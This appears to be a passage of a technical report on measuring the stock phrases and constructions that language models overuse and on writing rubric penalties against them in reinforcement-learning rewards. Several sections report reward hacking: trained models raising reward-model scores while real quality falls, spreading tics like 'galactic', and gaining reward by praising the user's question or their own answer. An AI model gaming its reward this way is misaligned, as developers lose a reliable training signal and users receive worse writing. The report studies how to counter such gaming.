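# Penalizing machine-sounding prose in rubric rewards for language models

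## Why model prose sounds alike, and how rewards shape it

Large language models learn most of their grammar and vocabulary in pretraining, by predicting the next word across a huge collection of mostly human text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. The assistant writes fluently, but many readers can recognize its prose within a paragraph because it overuses certain words and sentence structures. In this report, a tic is a word, phrase, construction or structural habit that a model uses far more often than human writers do in the same kind of text.

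Post-training works largely by rewarding some responses over others, so a developer who dislikes a tic can change the reward to discourage it. A style item is a scoring criterion for how a response is written, whatever its content. A penalty is a style item that names a fault and lowers the reward when the fault is present. (The antislop methods instead suppress listed phrases without any judge of the text.) The question behind all of this work is what happens to the other tics when a reward item reduces one. They might stay at the same level or fall too, or a new tic might become more common as the old one declines, which is called displacement.

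### Tics at five levels

Single words are the easiest to count. A word's over-representation ratio is its frequency in model text divided by its frequency in comparable human text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues report ratios above 100 for "tapestry", "camaraderie" and "intricate" in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Much plainer phrases can also be tics. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports 2,787 occurrences of "one of the most" in a corpus of model text and 870 in a large human one, a ratio of about 3.2 if the two corpora are equally long. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares 13 models with a human baseline and finds that seven of them use "delve into" over 1,000% more often. All 13 overuse "However" at the start of a sentence, by 332% on average. A single "However" is fine, and the only problem is how often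 models use it, so tics like this will be hard to handle with a reward that looks at one response at a time.

Model prose is also notorious for the sentence pattern "not X but Y", as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." That example comes from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), which counted the pattern in text from three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and in human writing of the same genres. In oratory, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the human speakers 14.9 times. In informal question-and-answer writing, the models used it 1.3 times and the humans 8.2 times. The samples are small, the human orators include Lincoln and Jefferson, and Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. If the figures are roughly right, a model can overuse or underuse the same construction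 depending on what it is writing.

A tic can also affect the structure of a whole response, as when the last paragraph of a short story explains the moral. Reinhart's running bibliography, *llm style*, summarizes a 2026 study by Russell and colleagues that extracted features of plot, perspective and theme from 5,000-word stories. The model-written stories over-explained their themes and had tidy, single-track plots, and such narrative features were enough to distinguish them accurately from human stories.

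The last level is stance, the attitude a response takes to its reader and to its own claims. Stance tics include opening with praise for the question and putting "it may be worth noting" before a plain fact. The evidence here is thinner, and the findings differ between models. Mansfield and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Reinhart, found more language of approval and admiration in GPT-4o's text than in human writing, but flattened emotion in GPT-5's. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o overuses softening words such as "barely" and "nearly", while Meta's Llama 3 models avoid them. In both studies, the models continued existing documents instead of answering a user, so the results are only indirect evidence about praise and hedging toward users.

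### The gap between model text and human text

To show that a model overuses a feature of language, researchers need human text that matches the model's in subject and genre. Reinhart and colleagues took roughly the first 1,000 words of each of 12,000 English texts and split each excerpt in half at a sentence boundary. Six models each continued the first half for about 500 words, and the researchers compared these continuations with the human author's second half. They built two corpora this way, one from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and one from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. After they removed texts on which any model had refused or failed, the corpora contained 9,615 and 8,290 texts.

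Four of the six models were instruction-tuned, meaning post-training had taught them to follow instructions. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two were the base versions of the Llama models, so the study could separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining.

The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing genres. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") at one and a half to two times. GPT-4o used the passive without an agent about half as often as people do. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. Given only the 66 rates, a classifier identified the source of 66% of unseen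 texts from seven options, compared with 14% for guessing, and it mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. The larger models showed the same patterns as the smaller ones, although they do better on other tests.

The design gave the base models an advantage because they only had to continue the text, as they do in pretraining, whereas the tuned models had to follow an instruction. But that instruction asked for the same style, tone and diction, and the tuned models had about 500 words in that style to work from, so the difference in task is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

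Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, repeated the split-text test on 16 models, including newer ones such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found a similar but messier pattern. They scored each continuation on six dimensions of style, such as narrative versus non-narrative, and measured its shift from the human original relative to the usual difference between two halves of a human text. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human originals, differing from them about as much as two human halves differ from each other. Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which behaves like a base model despite its preference training, did very well with ordinary random sampling but came second to last with the randomness turned off. When the researchers compared it with its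 chat version, they found that style on the first two dimensions shifted mainly in fiction and hardly at all in press and academic prose.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) is the closest to a replication on 2026 models. It examined 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but it is not a strict replication because it chose features that psycholinguists associate with slow reading. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word sequences than human writers, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for the actions of living things ("this asymmetry bites"). Clark and colleagues also translated each sentence into Japanese and back to see which features survive a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Within the open Olmo family, the difference between original and paraphrase grew from the base model to the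 instruction-tuned model, and again to the reasoning model. However, the trend is not all in one direction, as Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

Base models already write in a flatter style than people do. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes a study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues in which base models wrote news with less grammatical variety than journalists did. Post-training seems to make this mild sameness severe.

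### How reinforcement learning changes the writing

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, and for writing it commonly runs as a loop. The model in training, or policy, receives a prompt and samples a group of responses. Each response is a rollout. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, both sample 16 per prompt. A scoring system gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the training program subtracts the average reward of the group of $G$ rollouts to get the advantage:

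$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

An update to the policy's weights then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the loop starts again with new prompts. (The original version of the algorithm, group relative policy optimization, also divides by the spread of the group's rewards; Baldo and colleagues leave that out.)

Suppose four stories earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. If the two better stories contain "tapestry", the update raises the probability of that word along with the rest of their text, whether or not the word affected the score. Now suppose all four stories contain it and a penalty lowers each score by 0.2. The mean also drops by 0.2, so the advantages don't change and the penalty has no effect on the update for that prompt. A penalty can act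 only when some rollouts in the group have the fault and others don't.

In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, and in coding, from a program that runs tests. No program can judge a story by matching it against a reference, because two excellent stories on the same prompt may not share a sentence. Developers have two main substitutes for these automatic checks.

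A reward model learns from human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt $x$ and mark the better one, $y^+$, over the worse one, $y^-$. Training then adjusts the reward model's score $r$ so that

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

fits the recorded choices, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The finished model returns a single number and no reasons. It can pick up qualities that nobody managed to put into words, and it can equally pick up accidents of the data; Gunjal and colleagues mention response length and formatting quirks.

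A rubric reward starts from written criteria. A judge, which is another language model, reads the rollout and decides for each criterion $j$ whether the response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). With a weight $w_j$ on each of $k$ criteria, the reward in Gunjal and colleagues' scheme is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A story that meets criteria weighted 1.0 and 0.7 but misses one weighted 0.3 earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. An answer key is a rubric with one criterion, "the answer is correct". A developer can see which criteria a response missed, and can add one about prose style as easily as one about facts. The weakness, as Baldo and colleagues point out, is that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

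Both kinds of reward are proxies for quality, so a model can raise its reward without improving quality, or while making it worse. This is called reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues observed this when they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on a reward model's score alone, once as a counsellor and once as a writer of short stories. The reward-model score kept rising in both runs. On an external counselling test, scored separately from the reward, the counsellor peaked at 3.69 but averaged 3.39 over the last stretch of training. The story writer's score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 56.0.

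Verbal tics spread during training. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues say that one reply beginning with "Okay" is harmless, but it is a problem when most replies do. A reward model scores each rollout separately, so it doesn't lower a story's score because many others also contain "galactic".

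### Why the habits arise after pretraining

Reward hacking explains how a tic grows once the reward favours it, but not why models settle on particular words such as "Elias" or "delve". In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for 20,000 stories with bare prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

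They then searched the training data of OLMo 3, which its developers publish. The words are rare in the pretraining text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain any of them. The share of stories containing them rises with each stage of post-training. It is 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; 8.0% in the data for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. A small portion of the data, used late in training, apparently has a disproportionate influence. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but did not test, that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content found in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. Reinhart objects in *llm style* that they could have checked at which stage the names first become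 dominant, since OLMo's intermediate versions are public.

Human taste may be another cause. Boggia argues that the people who rank responses like confident, emphatic phrasing, and that preference training therefore makes models overuse "not X but Y". Boggia acknowledges that this is an inference. It draws on work by Juzek and Ward, who found no sign that model architecture, sampling method or raw training data explains the excess of "delve". They consider human feedback a plausible cause but don't claim to have shown it.

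In a small experiment on the reward, Clark and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence allowed a longer and a shorter wording, for instance with or without an optional "that", and in some runs the reward fell with length. When they removed the term that normally keeps a model close to its starting point, every run with a length penalty, however slight, settled almost entirely on the short form, whereas people use both forms and choose by context. The model also dropped "that" from constructions that were not in its training. Transfer to unrelated constructions was weak, appearing in only one of four, and only when the restraining term was removed.

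In the runs with no length penalty, both wordings earned the same reward, and without the restraining term the policy's use of the short form ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed.

Although this was a toy task, it is directly relevant to displacement. A reward item about length changed a grammatical habit that the reward did not cover, and the policy could still drift to an extreme in choosing between two wordings that the reward did not distinguish. A penalty on "not X but Y" likewise leaves every unlisted construction unscored. If a reward model in the same mix still scores emphatic prose higher, the policy can get those higher scores with another emphatic construction, and the penalty will detect only the disappearance of the old one.

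## Choosing which patterns to penalize

A reader who says that a text "sounds like AI" is usually reacting to something real, but the complaint is too general to score responses against. A developer needs a list of patterns that a program or a judge can look for. One way to build the list is to count what the model overuses relative to human writers, which finds repetition that nobody would notice in a single response. Another is to ask experienced writers and editors to mark what they would change, which finds faults that have no fixed wording.

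### Counting what a model overuses

The counting method starts by sampling the model on many prompts. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, used it to supply targets for a sampler and a training method that suppress phrases without a judge. They gave each model creative-writing prompts from Reddit, collected 2,000 responses, and counted every word, every pair of words (bigram) and every run of three (trigram). For bigrams and trigrams they first removed very common words such as "the" and "of". They then computed the over-representation ratio of each pattern $p$:

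$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where $f$ is the pattern's frequency in model text or in human text.

In results published in October 2025, Paech and colleagues found that gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers did. The ratio was 3,833 for "unsettlingly", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for the trigram "heart hammered ribs", which stands for phrases such as "her heart hammered against her ribs". They also wrote search patterns for the sentence form "It's not X, it's Y" and found it up to 6.3 times as often in some models' writing as in human writing.

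The ratio of 85,513 for "Elara" compares how often the name appears in model fiction with how often it appears in human text. If the name occurs once in 100 million words of human text, the model uses it less than once per 1,000 words of fiction. A sentence form with a ratio of 6 may bother readers more, because people already use it fairly often and the model uses it six times as often.

Rare words can inflate the ratio, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model writes 2,000 stories of 1,000 words each, and one story uses the name "Tobren" 40 times. That is 20 uses per million words. If the name appears twice in a human baseline of 100 million words, the human rate is 0.02 per million and the ratio is 1,000. With one human use the ratio would be 2,000, and with none it would be undefined. Suppose also that "flickered" appears once in each of 600 stories, or 300 times per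 million words, and that human writers use it 30 times per million. Its ratio is only 10, although a regular user would see it in about 30% of stories and would probably never see "Tobren".

Paech and colleagues guard against this by ignoring any pattern that does not occur in responses to at least three different prompts. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counts documents instead of mentions. For each text it checks whether a word appears at all within a window of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). If $c(w)$ of $N$ texts contain the word $w$, the estimated share is

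$$\ell(w) = \frac{c(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

and the word's score is the logarithm of the model's share divided by the human share. The added half keeps the score finite when no human text contains the word.

The formula reverses the order in the example when it is applied to whole stories. Suppose that 60 of 2,000 human stories contain "flickered" and none contain "Tobren". Before the logarithm, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.5, or 3, for "Tobren" and 600.5 / 60.5, or about 10, for "flickered". A name that appeared in 300 model stories and no human ones would still have a ratio of 601, so a name that models do overuse, such as "Elara", would still rank high after the correction.

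The document count also helps predict whether a penalty can work, because a penalty works only when some responses in a group have the fault and others don't. If a tic appears independently in 30% of responses, nearly every group of 16 has responses with and without it. If it appears in one response in 2,000, fewer than one group in 100 contains it.

The ratio can miss overused common words, because even a large excess may produce a modest ratio. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) therefore also computes the gap, the observed frequency minus the expected frequency, and flags a word if either measure is high. In the example, the gap is 270 per million for "flickered" and 20 per million for "Tobren". The gap would also pick up frequent phrases with a modest ratio, such as "one of the most".

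The choice of what to count can also hide tics. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that models and people differ in their use of many very common words, which researchers often delete before counting. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* proposes that a model's stock phrases recur with small grammatical changes or synonyms, so an exact search would count one habit as several weaker ones. Counting "hammered", "hammers" and "hammering" as one word catches the grammatical variants but not the synonyms.

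Sentence constructions are harder still, because a search pattern also matches harmless sentences. Boggia reports that 82% of a detector's matches for "not X but Y" were genuine in model text, but only 17% were in human text, where most matches were ordinary contrasts. If the detector found 100 matches in a model corpus and 100 in a human corpus of the same length, the ratio of raw counts would be 1, even though the model corpus had 82 genuine examples and the human corpus had 17. Developers therefore need to check a sample of matches by hand in both corpora before they trust a ratio for a construction.

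### Choosing the human baseline

Comparing a model's word frequencies with those of human text from a different genre can make ordinary prose look like a fault. Words like "nodded" and "whispered", for example, are far more common in fiction than in news articles. Suppose "nodded" appears 500 times per million words in a model's stories, 400 times in human fiction, and 20 times in general text. The model's rate is 1.25 times the rate in fiction but 25 times the rate in general text, so a developer who used general text would penalize a word that is normal in fiction.

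The *Antislop* results may partly reflect genre and prompts rather than the models' own habits. Paech and colleagues compared bigrams and trigrams with Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books, but they compared single words with wordfreq, a library of general word frequencies. They then listed the 120 most over-represented words for each of 67 models. "Nodded" was on 73.1% of the lists, "containment" on 77.6% and "addendum" on 74.6%. "Nodded" may be there only because it is common in fiction. The other two words probably come from prompts that invite stories in the form of secret case files. A comparison with human stories written to the same prompts would show whether the models overuse any of these words.

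A better baseline matches the subject as well as the genre. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) used GPT-4o to turn published paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction into 1,057 writing instructions, one per paragraph. They gave these instructions to three models, so each model paragraph had a human counterpart on the same subject. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model paragraphs. Phrases such as "sense of" and "mix of" were frequent in the model paragraphs and rare or absent in the human originals. All three models produced these patterns, even though they were prompted to avoid clichés.

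*The Economist* took a similar approach with its own articles. According to the account quoted by Gruber (2026), it gave four chatbots AI-generated summaries of the articles and asked them to write their own versions without consulting the web. The comparison holds the subject and publication fixed, but the chatbots could have copied wording from the summaries.

Without matched texts, researchers can separate style words from topic words afterwards. The engineering study compared abstracts from 2024 and 2025 with those from 2000 to 2022, found 188 words with excess use, and kept only the 122 that were style words. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) used a language model for this sorting in computer-science abstracts. It also restricted the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words, which excludes most names like Tobren.

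The age of the human text used for comparison also affects which patterns stand out. Brewster (2026) analysed 1,276 essays from 143 Substack publications. The average top essay had about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in 2026. A model that used ten per 1,000 words would have a ratio of about 10 against the older essays and 2 against the newer ones. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, reports that em dashes have also become more common in medical preprints. Whether the cause is machine assistance or human imitation, comparing a model with recent text can hide a tic because the human writing now contains more of it too.

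Text from before chatbots avoids that problem, but very old text creates another because human habits also change. If the baseline were nineteenth-century novels, a model would appear to overuse "okay". *SlopBench* (2026) compares models with human writing in several domains and finds the largest gap in em dash use. It recommends reporting that gap separately because the age of the human corpus could explain part of it.

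### Asking writers and editors

Chakrabarty and colleagues based their categories of faults on writers' edits. Eight writers, all with graduate training in creative writing, first edited 200 model-written paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it. Eighteen writers then edited all 1,057 paragraphs, making 8,035 edits. Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The remaining categories were purple prose (overly ornate writing), lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense.

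The writers chose "other" for only ten edits, so the seven categories covered nearly everything they wanted to change. They agreed less about which passages to edit. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and on average 57% of the text that one writer marked overlapped with another writer's markings. When two writers marked the same words, they could still disagree about the reason. One called "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché, and another called it unnecessary exposition.

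In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts, mainly in language technology and writing, to define slop. They reduced the definitions to seven codes under three themes: information utility, information quality and style quality. Five professional copy-editors tried out the codes, and three of them annotated the full set of news articles and answers to search queries. To measure agreement, all three marked the same 45 articles and 10 answers. The table reports agreement as Gwet's AC₁, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

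| Code | Fault | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Content that does not serve the question or purpose | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False or misleading statements | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where one belongs | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor organization that makes the text hard to follow | 0.51 |
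| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.24 |

The codes for structure and tone are the closest to what a style item measures, but they are among the least reliable. They are also the most common, each appearing in over 70% of the shared texts. "Formulaic structure" evidently covers too many things for editors to apply it consistently, so a developer would do better to list specific formulas.

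The editors agreed much more about where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked, regardless of the codes they assigned. But their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa between −0.12 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks worse when a label is uncommon, and the editors labeled only about 36% of articles as slop. A statistic less sensitive to that problem was still only 0.07 to 0.21. A rubric item that only scores whether a response sounds like AI would therefore lack a stable human standard.

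The faults that matter also depend on the task. In news, problems with tone, coherence, density, relevance and bias predicted whether a text was labeled slop. Factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors in short answers. A list of patterns based on one kind of writing may therefore penalize the wrong things in another.

Chakrabarty and colleagues could compare how often a pattern appeared with how often writers edited it, because they had both counts for the same paragraphs. One grammatical template, an article and noun followed by a preposition, another noun and a conjunction ("a mix of pride and"), was more common in the model text than in the human originals. The writers edited it 54% of the time, so overuse was a useful but imperfect guide to what they disliked.

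### Faults that counting misses

A string search can't identify a predictable plot, a vague answer or a paragraph that explains what the reader has already understood. Shaib and colleagues had no reliable automatic measure for relevance, factuality or coherence. They also tried to predict the overall slop label from countable features. The best set, which described sentence structure, scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is hard to interpret because the editors barely agreed on the label, but it gives little support for replacing editors with counts of such features.

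Some of these faults persist in the better model prose. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, higher-rated paragraphs needed fewer edits for clichés and awkward phrasing, but about as many for unnecessary exposition and lack of detail. A developer who relied only on phrase counts could remove many clichés without reducing the over-explaining.

Comparing model stories with human ones can help describe such faults as rubric items. *StoryScope* (2026) found that 30 core narrative features captured much of the difference between the two. For example, the human stories gave their protagonists more morally ambiguous choices and used more flashbacks and other departures from chronological order.

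Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a rubric in *POLARIS*, a method for training a small model to write long stories. They compared model stories with human ones and added penalties for templated language, predictable plots and overwrought prose. They added the last penalty after seeing that models trained toward the rubric's positive qualities began to write purple prose. Counting patterns in the original model's output could not have revealed this problem, because it appeared only during training.

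### What belongs on the list

A pattern is a good candidate for a penalty if the model overuses it, readers dislike it, and it has no common legitimate use.

Overuse should be measured in the model being trained, because how well known a pattern is doesn't reliably predict whether the model overuses it. *SlopBench* scored 16 kinds of pattern, including "delve", "tapestry" and "not X but Y". The median model used six of them, including three of the best known, no more than human writers did in any domain tested. The benchmark recommends dropping patterns that never distinguish models from people. In a reward, a penalty on such a pattern would mostly punish occasional normal use.

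There is less evidence about which patterns annoy readers. Shaib and colleagues' annotation guide included a five-point scale, from a minor issue to one that requires a complete rewrite, and a developer could collect the same ratings for each candidate pattern. According to the website Artificial Ideas, readers in Juzek and Ward's research reacted more negatively to "delve" than to other suspect words. If so, words that models overuse equally may still deserve different priorities.

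Many patterns that are easy to detect are unsuitable to penalize because they have legitimate uses. An Oxford comma is a normal choice of punctuation, and many lists have three items because there are three things to list, though Pew Research Center includes both among the signs of AI writing. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), human reviewers checked 80 English and Spanish story openings that counting had flagged, and confirmed 94% as slop. The others were genre conventions, such as "once upon a time". "However" at the start of a sentence is a harder case, because models overuse it but it also has legitimate uses.

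Paech and colleagues' software includes a whitelist for patterns that a developer wants to keep. It also limits how many patterns can come from those that never occur in the human corpus, whose model-to-human frequency ratios are undefined. In one list of 2,000 items, at most 80 of the 1,000 single words could come from that group. Paech and colleagues also recommend that a person review any list before deployment, because automatic selection could suppress a legitimate dialect or minority style.

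A list made for one model is only partly useful for another. Paech and colleagues combined each model's most over-represented words, bigrams and trigrams into a "slop fingerprint" of 200 items. Models in the same family had similar fingerprints, which differed from those of other families. Many items were still common across families. For example, "flickered" was among the top words for 98.5% of models. Broader categories of pattern seem to transfer better, since the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study made similar proportions of each kind of edit to text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models.

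Lists of patterns also go out of date as models change. *Beyond Via* found that newer models such as GPT-5 favour "via" and "beyond" in academic paper titles, and that the two words became clearly more common than expected in real titles only from 2025. A list based on older words such as "delve" would miss them. Developers therefore need to repeat the count for each new model. They also need to keep the figures for patterns they decide not to penalize, so that they can tell whether a tic they notice during training is new or was there from the start.

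## Writing a style item that a judge can apply

Once a developer has a list of patterns, each one must be written as an item that a judge can apply consistently to thousands of responses over a training run. The judge is usually given one prompt, one response and the text of the item. Published items vary widely in how much they leave to the judge's discretion.

### Opening praise and self-praise

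Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) give two very exact items in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They used rubric rewards to train Rubicon, a version of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some rollouts earned suspiciously high rewards early in training, so the researchers sorted them by the trick involved and wrote a "defence rubric" against two of the tricks, praising the user's question and praising one's own answer. A response that does either gets no reward.

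The judge first separates the main answer from any added commentary, then isolates the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break. That sentence is opening praise only if it praises or affirms the user's question, with words such as "great", "interesting" or "worth exploring".

The judge searches the whole text for three forms of self-evaluation. The first is a sentence that applies a favourable word to "this response" or "the above article". The second is a note, starting with "Note:" or an asterisk, that praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources. The third is praise of the answer in bold type. The judge returns true or false for each fault and quotes the offending words.

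The examples include near misses. "This is a great question" matches the definition of opening praise, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. Without that second example, a judge might penalize any first sentence containing "interesting". The labels are less helpful. Huang and colleagues mark matching examples "[PASS]", although a match means the response has the fault. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which includes instructions for writing criteria for coding agents, avoids this kind of confusion. On its five-point scale for faults, 1 always means the flaw is absent or minimal and 5 means it is severe.

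Exact wording also leads to wrong scores for some replies. A reply that begins "Sure. Great question!" passes because its first sentence is "Sure." "You clearly think deeply about this" passes because it praises the person rather than the question. If another part of the reward still favours praise, the policy may well learn to use the "Sure." opening during training. The rule could also give no credit to an honest answer, such as "Yes, this is a good question" when a student asks whether a thesis question is any good.

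Moonshot AI, the maker of the open model Kimi K2, used shorter and broader wording for the same two faults in 2025. Its rule on initial praise forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, so it covers "You clearly think deeply about this". Its rule on explicit justification covers any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it met the request. Moonshot distinguishes this from simply describing the content, so "This guide covers three routes" should pass and "This guide gives you everything you need to choose" should not.

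The broader definition has fewer gaps but more doubtful cases. One doubtful case is "I have kept this short, as you asked", which explains how the response met the request and which many users would find harmless.

Moonshot's core rubric also penalizes flattery, so a response can lose points twice for one opening compliment. *DRACO* (2026), another method that generates criteria for agents, instructs the model writing the criteria to check for this overlap. If one observable mistake would fail two criteria, they measure the same thing and one should be removed.

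### A rubric for plain narration

Huang and colleagues defined the style of whole answers much more loosely. Their "Plain Narrative" rubric describes a simple, restrained voice and has three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The voice should show calm acceptance, physical detail and understated emotion. The ideas should come from experience, without lecturing, and show the value of ordinary life without romanticizing it. The language should consist of short, plain sentences with specific sensory details and a natural rhythm. The rubric ends with instructions to treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure and to expect no clichés or generic statements about life.

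To illustrate the result, Huang and colleagues print the trained model's answer to "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The answer is a story about a solo trek in the Swiss Alps. They publish no scores for it, so the assessment that follows is this report's own.

The story has some of the physical detail that the first criterion calls for, such as frost-locked gravel and fingers numb inside thick gloves, but its emotion is not understated. The narrator's body is "a symphony of ache", and each step is "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living". On the second criterion, the story ends with a lecture about "the wild, untamed spirit that lives in all of us", and a sunrise on an Alpine ridge is not ordinary life. On the third, few of the sentences are plain. The mountain is "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion in the act of becoming", and the sentence just before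 that has the same form. A strict reader might give the story 2, 1 and 1, and the closing instructions should not raise its score.

The untrained Qwen model answers the same question by saying that it doesn't experience emotions or personal moments as humans do. It suggests a few possibilities, such as laughing with friends or finishing a difficult project, and asks for the user's own story. The prose is plainer than the trained model's, though "a challenge that pushed you beyond your limits" is also a stock phrase. This answer would also score badly, because it contains no narrative. A judge could reasonably prefer the mountain story, which at least has a narrator and a setting. No criterion concerns whether the narrator's experience is real, so the model isn't penalized for inventing one.

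One sample is weak evidence about the average response. Another published answer, in Chinese, comes closer to meeting the rubric. Asked whether its parents spoiled it, the trained model describes a father who works in a textile mill and hands over socks knitted from an old jumper, with crooked stitches. The answer still ends on a neat metaphor, in which the mornings on the father's back become calluses on the narrator's palm. However, Huang and colleagues chose the mountain story to show a reduced "AI-like" tone, so that story is a fair test of whether their wording excludes what they meant it to exclude.

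The wording has at least two weaknesses that could explain the failure. Huang and colleagues define a rubric as describing each score level, but the printed version of this one gives only the numbers 1 to 5. A judge has to invent the difference between a 2 and a 4. The ban on clichés also has no score of its own, so the judge must decide which of the three criteria should lose points for a cliché, and how many.

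The headings may add to the confusion. In this rubric, "compositional excellence" means short, plain sentences, but in another Rubicon rubric for creative and empathetic answers, the same heading covers linguistic sophistication and rhetorical artistry. If both rubrics trained the same model, they rewarded opposing styles.

### Anchors, exclusions and quotations

Rajendhran and colleagues give the judge much more help in the rubric for POLARIS. Of its ten penalties, four mainly concern style.

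| Penalty | Points | What the judge looks for | What belongs under another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or templated language | 0–15 | Stock phrases that would fit many unrelated stories; headings nobody requested | Predictable plots, ornate phrasing |
| Over-explanation | 0–15 | Stating the meaning of a scene after showing it; recycling a description | Summaries of events |
| Predictability and cliché | 0–8 | Formulaic plots, tidy endings, recycled imagery | Stock phrases, strained metaphors |
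| Overwrought language | 0–20 | Forced metaphors, sentences without a clear meaning, too many figures of speech | Generic phrasing, predictable plots |

Each item has anchors, which are short descriptions of what a range of scores means. For generic language, 0–3 means mostly specific prose with an occasional stock phrase, and 12–15 means that almost nothing distinctive remains. The judge must justify every score and say why it is not clearly higher or lower. For any penalty above zero, it must also give an exact quotation of no more than 12 words from the story. A developer can check those quotations with a program, but can't check a bare "3 out of 5" that way.

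Rajendhran and colleagues also tell the judge not to treat a feature as a problem merely because it appears. The judge should deduct points only when the feature noticeably reduces clarity, tension, credibility or engagement. This rule protects a writer who uses one familiar phrase for a reason, but it also leaves a repeated tic unpenalized when each use is harmless on its own.

Under the item on overwrought language, the judge can penalize a story for packing similes too closely together, even if each one is well made. The judge considers whether a reader would want to skim to escape the comparisons.

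On 180 unseen prompts judged by GPT-5.4, training lowered the mean penalty for generic language from 4.3 to 0.4, but the penalty for over-explanation only from 7.3 to 6.0. Purple prose, scored on a different benchmark, EQ-Bench Longform, went from 15.5 to 14.5 out of 20, where higher is worse. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a model can avoid recognizable phrases fairly easily, but has to write differently to stop over-explaining or overusing metaphors. The training recipe also included human stories as examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the style items' wording.

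#### Fault or virtue, yes/no or graded

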